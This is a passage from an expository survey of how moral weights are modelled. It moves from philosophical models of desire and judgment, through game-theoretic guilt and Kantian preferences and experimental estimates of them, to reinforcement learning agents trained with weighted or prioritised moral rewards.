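Her attachment also pushes her to revise her judgments, but her sensitivity works against this. Judgments have an order but no intensity, so Koutoungos measures their disorder by counting how many places the actions have to move. In the example, the first and third actions have to swap, so each moves two places, four in total. Completely reversing a list of five takes twelve, so the basic disorder is 4/12, or about 0.333. (Koutoungos gives extra weight to disorder near the top of the list, which we can ignore here.) Revising her judgments removes a share e/(S + e) of this disorder, which here is a quarter, or about 0.083.

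The agent's rationality, R, reflects how well she coordinates the two kinds of revision. At best their effects add up, and she removes 0.395 + 0.083 = 0.478. She removes less if they interfere with each other, as when someone tries to want money less while also telling herself that there is nothing wrong with wanting it.

S/(S + e) resembles a moral weight, which also runs from 0 to 1 when divided by its maximum. But a moral weight multiplies the ideality of an option, whereas S/(S + e) multiplies the gap between the agent's judgments and her desires. Koutoungos describes sensitivity as a second-order attitude that weighs against first-order desires, and in the model this attitude changes those desires by a definite proportion. If S and e are both 0, the fraction is undefined and the model makes no prediction. Frankfurt's wanton, who doesn't care which desire moves him, comes close to this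 case.

### Weak wills and calm passions

A theory with a single ranking can't easily describe someone who judges one option better and chooses another. Koutoungos's agent has two orders, so she can judge it best to return a wallet, want most to keep it, and act on the desire. If her S is 1 and her e is 3, she then removes a quarter of the mismatch in her desires and three quarters of the disorder in her judgments, which means she deals with the conflict mostly by making excuses. She becomes more coherent without behaving any better, so coherence alone is a poor measure of moral character.

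Koutoungos treats weakness of will as a limit on an agent's rationality and uses the model to reinterpret the characters in Aristotle's ethics. He thinks the self-controlled person is partly weak-willed if she never tries to weaken the desire she resists. By her own standards it would be better to get rid of the tension, but she doesn't do it. This seems too harsh on someone who has tried and failed, or who has a sick child to look after and no energy left for improving her desires.

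The model also has to account for Hume's observation that a calm passion need not be a weak one, since a passion that has become "a settled principle of action" usually stops causing noticeable agitation. An accountant who has been honest for thirty years may feel nothing as she locks the safe. If intensity means felt agitation, the intensity of her desire to be honest is close to zero, and the model would wrongly classify her as badly incoherent.

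Koutoungos's solution is to distinguish the strength of a desire from its intensity. Strength is a desire's resistance to losing its place in the order, and it appears only when another desire competes with it. The accountant's honesty, for example, becomes noticeable when someone offers her a bribe. This explains how a calm passion can affect behaviour, but not how it became strong. Hume's remarks on sympathy suggest part of an answer, since he thought people who share a sentiment reinforce it in each other. The distinction also creates a difficulty for the model's arithmetic, because the figure of 0.526 depends only on intensities and so can't be used to predict what someone with strong, calm desires will do.

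### Problems with the measure

Koutoungos stipulates his measures and describes them as pure percentages, but his measure of mismatch can exceed 100 per cent. Suppose we use Ruth's desirability scores as intensities. She judges returning the wallet best and keeping it worst, but her intensities are 0 for returning it, 4 for the counter and 10 for keeping it. Returning and keeping are each 10 points out of place, so the mismatch is 20/14, or 143 per cent. Halving the measure would solve the problem, and Koutoungos accepts that better formulas are possible, but the choice of formula affects every other number in the model.

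Even with a better formula, the share of the mismatch that an agent removes doesn't determine what she does. In the example with five actions, she could remove three quarters of the mismatch by shifting intensity from the third action to the first, until the first had about 0.49 and the third about 0.61. She would still want the third action most. If she instead strengthened only her desire for the first action, she would want it most once its intensity passed 0.8, although she would have removed only about 68 per cent of the mismatch by then. An agent who makes less progress by Koutoungos's measure can therefore be the one who does what she judges best.

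Adding the two kinds of revision is also questionable. The 0.395 is a proportion of the total intensity of her desires, and the 0.083 is a proportion of the places in a list. Koutoungos notes that neither number has a unit, but that doesn't make them comparable, any more than 10 per cent of a journey is comparable to 10 per cent of a salary. He himself says that judgments and desires are too different for any function to convert revisions of one into revisions of the other. R depends on the combined total, so it has the same problem.

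He doesn't fit the model to any data, and R would be especially hard to test. He represents the cooperation between the two revisions as an angle, but calculates it from the amount of incoherence the agent has removed, so it can't independently explain that amount. The ratio of S to e is more promising. If it is a stable trait, a person who removes three quarters of a large mismatch should also remove three quarters of a small one. Researchers could test this by asking people how strongly they want each option before and after they deliberate.

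## What do games and experiments show about a moral weight in people?

Economists usually estimate a moral weight from people's choices. They write down a utility function with an unknown weight, ask people to choose between options that differ in money and fairness, and find the weight that best fits their choices. The estimate depends on what the weight multiplies. Two models both include a weight κ (kappa), but they predict quite different behaviour in the same game.

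The game is a prisoner's dilemma, as in Sen's discussion of meta-rankings, but with slightly different payoffs. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player who cares only about her own payoff still defects.

### Guilt as a cost

Lorini and Mühlenbernd (2018) start from a fairness norm they attribute to the philosopher John Rawls, under which inequality is acceptable only if it benefits the worst-off. They therefore define the ideality of an outcome as the lower of the two players' payoffs. Ideality is 3 when both players cooperate, 1 when both defect, and 0 when only one defects.

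A player feels guilty if she could have brought about a fairer outcome, given what the other player did. In the formula that Lorini gives in his 2017 lecture,

utility = payoff − κ × (best ideality she could have reached − actual ideality).

Here κ measures how far she has internalised the norm, and it can be any number from 0 upwards.

Suppose Leila plays against Sam, who cooperates. If Leila defects, she gets 5, but the ideality is 0 when it could have been 3, so her utility is 5 − 3κ. If she cooperates, she gets 3 and feels no guilt. She does at least as well by cooperating when 3 ≥ 5 − 3κ, which means κ ≥ 2/3.

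If Sam defects, Leila gets 1 by defecting and feels no guilt, because cooperating would only have reduced the lower of the two payoffs to 0. If she cooperates, she gets 0, and the ideality is 0 when it could have been 1. Her utility is then −κ, which is below 1 for every κ, so she won't cooperate with someone she knows will defect, however sensitive she is to this norm.

Usually she doesn't know. If p is the probability she gives to Sam's cooperating, the same utilities imply that she cooperates when

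p ≥ (1 + κ)/(4κ − 1),

as long as κ is at least 2/3. With a κ of 1, she has to be two-thirds confident in Sam. With a κ of 2, about 43 per cent is enough. The required confidence never falls to 25 per cent, however large κ becomes. A researcher who sees Leila defect therefore can't tell whether she has little concern for fairness or little trust in Sam, unless he also finds out what she expects.

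### The exploited cooperator

According to this formula, Leila feels guilty when she cooperates and Sam exploits her, because she could have raised the lowest payoff, her own, from 0 to 1 by defecting too. That is strange, since a student who shares her lecture notes and gets nothing back may feel foolish or resentful, but hardly guilty. "Regret" seems a better word for Leila's feeling, and Lorini compares his utility function to those of regret theory, in which people take account of how much they will regret a choice.

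The choice of word matters because the term affects behaviour. Without it, Leila would cooperate when p ≥ 1/(3κ − 1), so with a κ of 1 she would need a confidence of only one half. A researcher who finds that she starts to cooperate at a confidence of one half will estimate her κ at 1.5 if his model includes the exploited cooperator's guilt, and at 1 if it doesn't.

The definition of ideality matters even more. *Moral Guilt* (Gaudou, Lorini and Mayor, 2013) presents an earlier version of the model and distinguishes moral guilt, which comes from violating one's own standards, from guilt about disappointing other people's expectations. It also considers a second standard, based on Harsanyi's utilitarianism, which defines an outcome's ideality as the sum of the payoffs. Under this standard, mutual cooperation in Leila's game has an ideality of 6, one-sided defection 5 and mutual defection 2.

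If Sam cooperates, defecting now lowers the pair's total by only 1 point, so Leila defects unless κ is at least 2. If Sam defects, her own defection lowers the total by 3 points, so she cooperates once κ reaches 1/3. With a κ of 1, she would therefore defect if Sam cooperates and cooperate if he defects, the reverse of what she does under Rawls's standard with the same κ. This odd pattern depends on the payoffs. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which Gaudou and colleagues used in their simulation, both thresholds are 1, and above that she cooperates whatever Sam does.

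### Acting as everyone should

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, model a different moral concern, inspired by Kant's principle that people should act only on maxims they could will to be universal laws. *Homo moralis* partly wants a high payoff for herself and partly wants to act in the way that would give her the highest payoff if everyone acted alike:

utility = (1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × payoff if both players acted as she does.

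Here κ runs from 0 to 1. If Leila defects against a cooperating Sam, she gets 5, but she would get 1 if both of them defected, so her utility is 5(1 − κ) + κ, or 5 − 4κ. If she cooperates with a defecting Sam, she gets 0, but she would get 3 if both cooperated, so her utility is 3κ. The two models give her these utilities:

| Leila's choice | Sam's choice | Payoff | Utility with guilt | Utility as *Homo moralis* |
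|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| defect | cooperate | 5 | 5 − 3κ | 5 − 4κ |
| cooperate | defect | 0 | −κ | 3κ |
| defect | defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As *Homo moralis*, Leila cooperates when she expects Sam to cooperate if 3 ≥ 5 − 4κ, which means κ ≥ 1/2. She cooperates when she expects him to defect if 3κ ≥ 1, which means κ ≥ 1/3. Once κ is at least 1/2, cooperating is at least as good for her as defecting whatever Sam does, so game theorists call it dominant. If κ is between 1/3 and 1/2, she cooperates only if she expects Sam to defect.

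These thresholds assume that Leila must choose one act or the other. Alger and Weibull also allow strategies that leave the choice to chance, and cooperation then requires a higher κ. Suppose Leila's κ is 1/2, Sam cooperates, and she tosses a coin to decide. Her expected payoff is 4. If both players tossed coins, it would be 2.25, the average of 3, 0, 5 and 1. With κ at 1/2, her utility is the average of 4 and 2.25, which is 3.125, slightly more than the 3 she gets from cooperating. If she can choose any probability, cooperating with certainty is dominant only when κ is at least 2/3.

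Both models can produce cooperation, but for different reasons. With guilt, Leila compares what happened with what she could have achieved given Sam's choice, so if he defects, she can defect without guilt. As *Homo moralis*, she gives some weight to a situation in which Sam acts as she does, even when she knows he won't. At a κ of 1, his actual choice makes no difference to her, and she is like someone who takes her litter home from a beach where everyone else has left theirs. Her moral concern is with the payoff she herself would get if they both followed the same rule, not with Sam's payoff as such.

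The two values of κ aren't comparable either. When κ is 0.6 and the players have no coin to toss, *Homo moralis* always cooperates, while a player who feels guilt always defects.

### Which weights survive?

Both pairs of researchers ask whether evolution would favor a positive κ, given that guilt and morality sometimes lead people to give up money.

Lorini and Mühlenbernd let agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Each agent learns by fictitious play, assuming that her partner will cooperate as often as he has so far and choosing her best reply. They then analyse how types of agent spread through a population according to their long-run results. They find that high sensitivity to the fairness norm benefits agents in the long term if they have time to settle into mutual cooperation, and that cooperativeness and sensitivity can evolve together in a population that begins with only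 defectors.

A simple example shows why the number of rounds matters. When two agents with a κ of 1 meet, they start by cooperating, and each gets 3 points in every round. A selfish agent who meets one of them gets 5 in the first round, but his partner then expects him to defect and defects herself, so he gets 1 in every later round. After two rounds, he and each member of the cooperating pair have 6 points, and from the third round on he falls behind. The partner he exploited is only 1 point worse off than if she had defected from the start.

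Alger and Weibull study a population whose members meet in pairs without knowing each other's preferences. Their index of assortativity, σ, is the probability that a rare newcomer with new preferences meets another newcomer of the same kind. It is 0 if people meet at random and 1/2 if they interact with their siblings. They show that the evolutionarily stable degree of morality is κ = σ.

The reason is visible in the utility function. A newcomer who plays some strategy meets a fellow newcomer with probability σ and an established member of the population otherwise. Her average payoff is therefore

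(1 − σ) × payoff against the established strategy + σ × payoff if both play the new one.

This is what *Homo moralis* with κ = σ maximises. If everyone in the population already has these preferences, they are playing the strategy that would be best for a newcomer, so no newcomer can do better. If people meet at random, σ is 0 and selfish people survive. If siblings play Leila's game without coins, their κ of 1/2 is just enough for them to cooperate.

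*Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to this theorem and then repairs it. The repaired theorem still fails if players may settle on equilibria in which they randomise. In that case, any stable preference produces the same behaviour as a form of altruism. Evolutionary theory therefore gives some reason to expect people to have motives other than self-interest, but less reason to expect those motives to be Kantian.

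The two results also differ in why sensitive agents do well. In the guilt model, they meet the same partner again and can respond to what he did, while in Alger and Weibull's model they tend to meet people like themselves. Both results explain why a moral weight could persist, but measuring that weight in people takes experiments.

### Is generosity consistent?

A weight can describe a person's generosity only if her choices fit some stable utility function. James Andreoni and John Miller tested whether people's choices do in *Giving According to GARP* (2002). The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) is, roughly, that if someone chooses one division of money when she could have had another, she shouldn't later choose the second when she could have had the first with something to spare.

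Participants divided tokens between themselves and an anonymous person. The tokens' value to each of them varied, so benefiting the other person sometimes took a small sacrifice and sometimes a large one. Nearly everyone's choices came close to satisfying the axiom, so we can speak of a preference for giving, at least within this task. But their preferences differed. Some kept everything, some equalised the payoffs, and others gave the tokens to whoever would get more out of them.

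The last two groups can't be placed on a single scale of generosity, because which one gives more depends on what the tokens are worth to each person. Suppose a participant has ten tokens, each worth 1 point to her and 3 points to the other person. An equaliser gives away 2.5 tokens, so that both get 7.5 points, while someone who maximises the total gives away all ten. If each token is instead worth 3 points to her and 1 to the other person, the equaliser gives away 7.5 tokens and the maximiser gives none. The two differ in what they regard as ideal, as two agents do in the guilt model when one follows Rawls and the other Harsanyi.

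Molly Crockett and colleagues (2014) measured how people trade money against harm. Participants chose between options that combined different sums of money with different numbers of painful electric shocks. The shocks went sometimes to the participant and sometimes to an anonymous stranger, but the participant always got the money. Most people gave up more money to spare the stranger than to spare themselves.

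The experiment doesn't show that most people care more about strangers than about themselves. The same person might keep every token in a giving game, where keeping them leaves the stranger no worse off than before. She may object strongly to profiting from someone's pain but feel no duty to share a windfall. The experiment measures the rate at which people trade money against shocks, but we can't infer a person's moral weight from this rate alone, just as we can't infer Ruth's from the sum at which she would keep a wallet.

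### Estimating a Kantian weight

Van Leeuwen and Alger (2023), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, estimated κ for *Homo moralis* directly. They recruited 136 people at Tilburg University and had each of them play 18 two-player games, six of each of three kinds:

- In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, the second player sees what the first has done before choosing.
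- In a trust game, the first player can invest in the second, who then either shares the gain equally or keeps most of it.
- In an ultimatum game, the first player proposes an equal or an unequal division, and the second can reject an unequal one at a cost to both.

Participants said what they would do in both roles and in every situation that could arise. They also predicted what other people would do. They earned money for the outcome of one game and for the accuracy of a prediction in another. Their predictions help to distinguish a lack of morality from a lack of trust.

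A trust game played for points worth money shows how the design distinguishes a Kantian concern from a dislike of inequality. If the first player doesn't invest, both get 30. If she invests and the second player keeps the gain, she gets 10 and he gets 90. If he shares it, both get R, which is 50 in one version and 70 in another. If she is sure he would keep the gain, she doesn't expect to receive R, so changing it shouldn't affect whether she invests if she cares only about the final payoffs.

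The size of R can affect what *Homo moralis* does, because she also considers what would happen if both players followed her strategy. Suppose she doesn't mind being behind and would share the gain if she moved second. She then invests if κ is at least 1/3 when R is 50, or at least 1/5 when R is 70. If her κ is 1/4, raising R from 50 to 70 would lead her to invest, even though she still expects to get 10.

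Van Leeuwen and Alger add two terms for inequality to the utility of *Homo moralis*:

utility = (1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × payoff if both acted alike − α × amount behind − β × amount ahead.

A positive α means someone dislikes having less than the other player, and a positive β means she dislikes having more. The main results exclude 24 people who each had at least one implausibly large estimate among the three. For the remaining 112, the median κ was 0.10 and the mean was 0.13, with individual estimates ranging from −0.16 to 0.72.

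Van Leeuwen and Alger also fitted the whole group's choices, first as if one person had made them all and then as if two types of people had.

| Model | Share of people | α | β | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One type | 100% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Two types: type 1 | 62% | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Two types: type 2 | 38% | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The two types have the same Kantian weight, κ, and differ mainly in β. In the sequential prisoner's dilemmas, type 2 chose to defect in every situation 84 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for type 1. The large difference in cooperation therefore has little to do with κ.

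A κ of 0.10 is far too small to make Leila cooperate by itself, but it can change her decision when she has another motive to cooperate. Suppose Sam cooperates, so cooperating has a utility of 3 for her. With the estimates for type 2, defecting has a utility of 4.6, so she defects. With the estimates for type 1, defecting has a utility of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 − 0.35 × 5 = 2.85, so she cooperates. If we set κ to 0 and keep the other type 1 estimates, defecting has a utility of 3.25, so she defects.

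### How firm is the estimate?

Adding κ improved the fit of the group models, and the estimate of κ hardly changed when van Leeuwen and Alger allowed for reciprocity, the tendency to treat people according to how they have behaved. The evidence for individuals is weaker. Van Leeuwen and Alger looked for the model that best described each person's choices, using a criterion that penalises unnecessary parameters. The best model included κ for only 21 of the 112 people, compared with 77 for β. For another 21, the best model was pure self-interest. Eighteen games may be too few to detect a small moral concern in one person, so some of the other 91 people may have had one too.

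The estimate also depends on how people value money. In their main analysis, van Leeuwen and Alger assumed that each extra point is worth the same. When they assumed instead that each extra point is worth less than the last, as it is for people who avoid risk, κ for the whole group doubled to 0.20 and β fell from 0.24 to −0.01. The second assumption also fitted the choices better.

The ultimatum game helps explain the change in β. Proposing an equal division is both fair and safe, since the other player can't reject it. A model that leaves out caution must therefore treat cautious proposals as evidence that people dislike being ahead. Lorini's weighted sum had the same problem of units, but here it arises with real data.

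### Predicting a choice the model hasn't seen

A model with more parameters almost always fits existing choices at least as well as one with fewer, so van Leeuwen and Alger also tested their model's predictions. They left out one game at a time, estimated each person's parameters from the other 17, and predicted what that person would do in the missing game. Guessing at random would have been right 20.8 per cent of the time.

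| Motives in the model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Self-interest only | 48.8% |
| Self-interest and inequality | 55.2% |
| Self-interest, inequality and κ | 55.5% |
| Self-interest, inequality and reciprocity | 59.1% |
| All of these | 58.8% |

Allowing for people's attitudes to inequality clearly improves the model's predictions. Adding κ as well raises accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, or about six more correct predictions out of roughly 2,000. Once the model includes reciprocity, adding κ makes the predictions slightly worse. κ helps more when the model allows for risk aversion, and it then improves the predictions substantially if the model assumes that everyone belongs to one or two types.

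Even this test is easy, because the missing game was always one of six similar games that the same person played within the same hour. Success would show that a weight carries over from one trust game to another, but not that it extends to decisions such as how much income to report on a tax return, or that it lasts from one year to the next. A harder test would estimate each person's κ from the trust games alone, use it to predict her choices in the prisoner's dilemmas, and repeat the exercise some months later. If people's ranking from most to least Kantian stayed roughly the same, that would be good evidence of a trait, even if everyone's estimate rose or fell.

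### Same weight, different setting

People often behave differently when the setting changes, and this may be because the social norms differ, even if their moral weight stays the same. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber (2013) developed a way to measure these norms. They asked people to rate how socially appropriate various actions were and rewarded them for giving the same rating as others, so the raters had a reason to report the norm they thought everyone shared rather than their personal opinion. Krupka and Weber then estimated how much weight a separate group gave to these ratings when choosing how to divide money.

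A made-up example shows how the ratings can explain a change in behaviour. Suppose a participant can end up with either all of £10 or half of it, and her utility is the money she gets plus 3 times the rating of her action. In one version, the money starts out as hers, and raters score keeping it all at −0.5. In the other, the money starts out divided equally, and they score taking the other person's half at −1. They score an equal division at +1 in both versions.

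| Version | Utility of ending with £10 | Utility of ending with £5 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money starts as hers | 8.5 | 8 | keep it all |
| Money starts out divided | 7 | 8 | leave it divided |

She is more generous in the second version, although her weight is 3 in both. Krupka and Weber studied a pair of games much like these and found that differences in the ratings helped explain differences in behaviour.

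The method has two limits. The weight alone cannot predict behaviour in a new setting, because a researcher first has to collect ratings there. The ratings also describe a social norm, so the weight measures moral sensitivity only for people who accept that norm as their own.

Inequality can have a similar effect. In *Guilt and Fairness*, Stringhi (2026) found that doubling the first player's initial allocation in a trust game roughly halved the frequency of prosocial behaviour. Players chose "In" 34.4 per cent of the time in the original game and 14.1 per cent in the new one. Stringhi attributes the change mainly to the second player's dislike of ending up with less than the first. If this is right, the same concern for equality can make a person share with an equal and withhold from someone richer, so a drop in generosity of this size is compatible with a constant moral weight.

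Fehr and Wu argue in *An agenda for real-world fairness research to inform policy and organizations* that concerns about fairness depend on whom people compare themselves with, what they think others deserve, social norms, early experience and institutions. An employee may accept earning less than her manager but resent earning less than the colleague at the next desk. Some of these influences probably change what she regards as fair, and others may change how much fairness matters to her. An estimate from anonymous strangers in a laboratory may therefore be a poor guide to how she will behave at work.

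### Moral wiggle room

Some behaviour is hard to explain with any fixed weight on outcomes. In 2007 Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang reported experiments on what they called moral wiggle room. When participants knew that the option that paid them more would hurt another person, most gave up a little money to be fair. Other participants didn't know how their choice would affect the other person but could find out for free. Many chose not to, and selfish choices were more common in this group.

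Suppose Leila can take 6 pounds or 5, and two cases are equally likely. In the first, the other person gets 1 pound if she takes 6 and 5 pounds if she takes 5, so her interests conflict with fairness. In the second, he gets 5 pounds if she takes 6 and 1 pound if she takes 5, so her interests agree with fairness. Suppose also that she loses 0.3 points of utility for every pound by which she is ahead.

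| Case | Take £6 | Take £5 |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 6 − 0.3 × 5 = 4.5 | 5 |
| No conflict | 6 − 0.3 × 1 = 5.7 | 5 − 0.3 × 4 = 3.8 |

If Leila finds out which case she is in, she takes 5 pounds in the first and 6 in the second, for an average utility of 5.35. If she doesn't find out, the best she can do is take 6 pounds, for an average utility of 5.1, so she should look. With other weights, she still can't expect to lose by looking, because someone who cares only about outcomes can always ignore free information. At worst she would be indifferent, as a selfish player would be, but a selfish player wouldn't have been fair when she knew the facts.

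One explanation, from Dietrich and List's theory, is that the other person's loss may not be among Leila's motivating reasons until she sees it, and she may avoid looking because she can predict that it would move her. Another explanation is that she wants to think of herself as fair, and taking 6 pounds threatens that image less if she doesn't know how it affects the other person.

A third explanation keeps the weight fixed but changes what it multiplies. Suppose Leila feels no guilt about inequality as such, but loses 1.5 points if she *knowingly* takes the extra pound at the other person's expense. When she knows the consequences, she takes 5 pounds, because taking 6 would be worth only 6 − 1.5 = 4.5 to her. If she can avoid knowing, she takes 6 and feels no guilt, whereas finding out would give her an average of 5.5. She and the Leila who minds inequality make the same choice whenever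 both know that fairness and money conflict, so an experiment in which people always know the consequences can't distinguish them.

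## How do learning machines combine task goals with moral considerations?

Researchers have to infer how much weight a person gives to moral considerations from the person's choices, but the designer of a learning machine can set that weight and then observe what the machine does. Most research on such machines uses reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, tries out actions and receives a number, the reward, after each one. Over many attempts, the agent learns a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation, that earns as much total reward as possible. Later rewards usually count for less in this total.

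A designer can give a learning agent two rewards, one for its task and one for its moral conduct. These rewards play the same roles as desirability and ideality in Lorini's weighted sum. But a reward is only a training signal, so giving an agent a moral reward doesn't by itself show that the agent values anything.

### Embedding a moral reward

In *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) build the moral reward from two parts. The agent loses 1 point whenever it breaks a norm and gains up to 1 point for a praiseworthy action, whether or not a norm requires that action.

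In one example, an agent finds rubbish blocking its way to work. Throwing it aside is quick but may hit another agent standing there, and carrying it to a bin takes longer. The task reward is 20 points for arriving and −1 for each step before that. The moral reward is −1 for hitting the other agent and +1 for using the bin.

The two objectives have a strict order. A policy is ethical if it never breaks a norm and earns as much praise as any policy could. Among ethical policies, the best one has the highest task reward. Standard learning algorithms can't follow this order directly because they maximise a single number, so Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues add the rewards together:

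total reward = task reward + wₑ × moral reward.

They then look for an ethical weight, wₑ, large enough that every policy with the highest total is also best under the strict order. This procedure is called ethical embedding.

### How large must the weight be?

Suppose a robot in Ruth's position has only two policies, and her scores are its rewards. Keeping the wallet earns 10 points of task reward and no moral reward. Returning it in person earns no task reward and 10 points of moral reward. The robot returns the wallet if 10wₑ is greater than 10, so any weight above 1 is enough. If returning the wallet earned only 2 points of moral reward, the weight would have to be above 5. In general,

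wₑ > extra task reward from the less ethical policy ÷ moral reward it gives up.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a sufficient weight always exists if the environment has finitely many states and actions and at least one ethical policy is possible. In a finite environment, there are only finitely many policies to compare, apart from those that randomise, so one of the ratios of task gain to moral loss is the largest. Otherwise, a series of policies might lose less and less moral reward for the same task gain, and no weight would be enough for all of them.

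The second condition excludes dilemmas like that of the soldier who feels obliged both to kill and not to kill. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set these aside, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argued that a machine can do no worse than a person when there are good arguments for every option. The theorem also concerns only the best policy, so the agent still needs a learning algorithm that can find it.

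To compute the weight, they first find the convex hull, the set of policies that have the highest total at some positive weight. They then compare the most ethical policy in this set with the second most ethical. Without the first step, the weight could be too low. Suppose Ruth's robot could also leave the wallet at the counter, for 4 points of each reward. Comparing that option with returning the wallet would suggest a weight of just over ⅔. At that weight the robot would still keep the wallet, because keeping it has a total of 10 and either alternative has less than 7.

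In the rubbish example, the convex hull contains three policies:

| Policy | Task reward | Moral reward | Best when wₑ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
| Avoid hitting the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Always use the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The last two policies differ by 0.84 in task reward and 0.12 in moral reward, so they score equally when moral reward has a weight of 7 (0.84 ÷ 0.12). With a weight of 7.1, the agent learned to use the bin within 1,500 attempts.

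Under the middle policy, the agent avoids hitting anyone and so breaks no norm, yet the policy doesn't meet the definition of an ethical policy because the agent could have earned more praise. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues recognise that some actions are good without being obligatory, but their strict order makes the agent perform them no matter how much they hinder its task. The theorem doesn't settle whether an agent should have to do this. A designer who finds the requirement too demanding could set the weight at 6.

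### A weight for each environment

The required weight depends on how strong the temptations in the environment are. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) applies the method to a simulated agent with an instruction to follow, a penalty for pushing people and a reward for rescuing them. A weight of 0.53 is enough if the agent always begins in the same state, but the weight has to be 3.56 for it to behave ethically from every possible state, because the temptation in one of those states is unusually strong.

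*An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) uses a game with more than 10⁶⁴ states, far too many for the exact method. Five agents gather apples, and each needs 40 to survive. Efficient agents succeed in 85 per cent of attempts to pick an apple and inefficient agents in 15 per cent, so the inefficient agents survive only if the others put apples in a shared donation box.

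They first trained a reference group of agents with an algorithm that puts the moral reward strictly first. Then they searched for the lowest weight that produced nearly as much moral reward. They tested the midpoint of the range 0 to 10, kept the half that contained the threshold, and repeated this until they had tested six weights.

| Efficient agents | Ethical weight | Everyone survives, with this weight | Everyone survives, with a weight of 0 |
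|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2.5 | 100% | 10% |
| 4 of 5 | 1.72 | 98% | 66% |

An agent that donates an apple loses 1 point of task reward and gains 0.7 points of moral reward, so the gain offsets the loss when the moral reward has a weight of about 1.43. The weights in the table are higher, presumably because donating also takes time that an agent could spend gathering. Weights of 5 or more reduced the task reward and hardly improved the agents' moral conduct.

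An ethical weight is therefore a poor measure of moral sensitivity. An agent trained with a weight of 3.56 isn't more moral than one trained with 0.53 if each always does what its moral reward favours. The higher weight only allows the moral reward to outweigh larger task rewards for acting otherwise.

Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, extend the approach to several ranked values. They train a simulated self-driving car on safety, comfort and achievement (the car's own task). The car's behaviour depends on how the designer ranks these values.

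### Limits and priorities

A designer can set a limit on moral violations instead of choosing a weight, and let the agent pursue its task within that limit. In constrained reinforcement learning, the limit usually applies to the average number of violations. A common method subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward for each violation. The penalty rises while the average is above the limit and falls while it is below. The method still uses a weighted sum of task reward and moral violations, but the algorithm adjusts the weight during training.

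Lexicographic reinforcement learning keeps the rewards separate and ranks them. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms that maximise the first reward, then maximise the second without reducing the first, and a proof that these algorithms converge on policies that respect this order. The priorities resemble those in logic-based ethical planning, but the agent learns its policy by trial and error.

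A limit on the average number of violations per game can still allow many in a single game. An agent that commits one violation in every second game has the same average as one that commits five in every tenth game and none in the rest. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) therefore tests a rule that applies to each game separately. Task reward counts only if the agent stays within a limit on violations in that game, and each violation also subtracts 1 point. With a limit of one, a game with 34 task points and one violation scores about 33, while a game with 40 task points and two violations scores about −2.

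They trained agents in Craftax, a survival game in which killing harmless creatures is an easy way to get food. Agents trained only on the task killed at least one such creature in 95 per cent of games and averaged 37.1 points. The following agents had similar task rewards:

| Training method | Mean task reward | Games with more than one killing | Mean killings in the worst tenth of games |
|---|---|---|---|
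| Limit of one per game | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The gap between the two kinds of limit is small here, but it was much larger in a second scenario, where the violation was cutting down too many trees. Agents limited to one violation per game committed more than one in 10 per cent of games, compared with 55 per cent for agents with an average limit. This measure favours the per-game limit because it is based on exactly what that limit restricts. Singh and colleagues also used only one game world and three training runs per setting, one of which collapsed in the second scenario. Still, a limit that applies to each occasion often makes more moral sense, because we wouldn't accept that a driver who ran over two people had made up for it by driving safely all year.

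### When the moral reward is wrong

All these methods depend on a moral reward that records the right events. In a third scenario, Singh and colleagues wanted agents to use force only in self-defence, so they counted killing a hostile creature more than five squares away as a violation. As they acknowledge, this rule also counts killing a distant archer in self-defence as a violation.

The methods respond differently to such a mistake. If the moral reward has strict priority, or a weight large enough to have the same effect, the agent will let the archer kill it. With a limit of one violation per game, it can shoot one archer but not two. With a moderate weight, it will shoot back if surviving earns enough task reward. Strict priority prevents the agent from giving up moral reward for task reward, even when the designer has specified the moral reward incorrectly.

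Rewards for good conduct can go wrong too. Suppose the agent in the rubbish example could take the rubbish out of the bin and put it back for another point. If moral points had a high weight, doing this all day might score higher than going to work, and a strict moral priority would require it. A limit on violations avoids this problem because the agent gains little or nothing by doing better than the limit requires, but for the same reason it doesn't encourage the agent to help anyone.

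### Testing motives by raising the cost

Someone who didn't design a machine may know only how it behaves. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and Yale, proposes a way to test from behavior whether an agent acts for a moral reason. It compares two charity volunteers, one who wants to help and one who wants to impress a date. If the shifts get longer, the first should keep volunteering for longer. More generally, an agent that acts for a moral reason should change its behavior less when the action becomes more burdensome than an agent that does the same thing for another reason.

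The test has two criteria. The more moral agent must be less sensitive to cost in morally relevant actions, and it must still respond to cost in morally neutral ones. The second criterion excludes agents that persist at everything regardless of cost.

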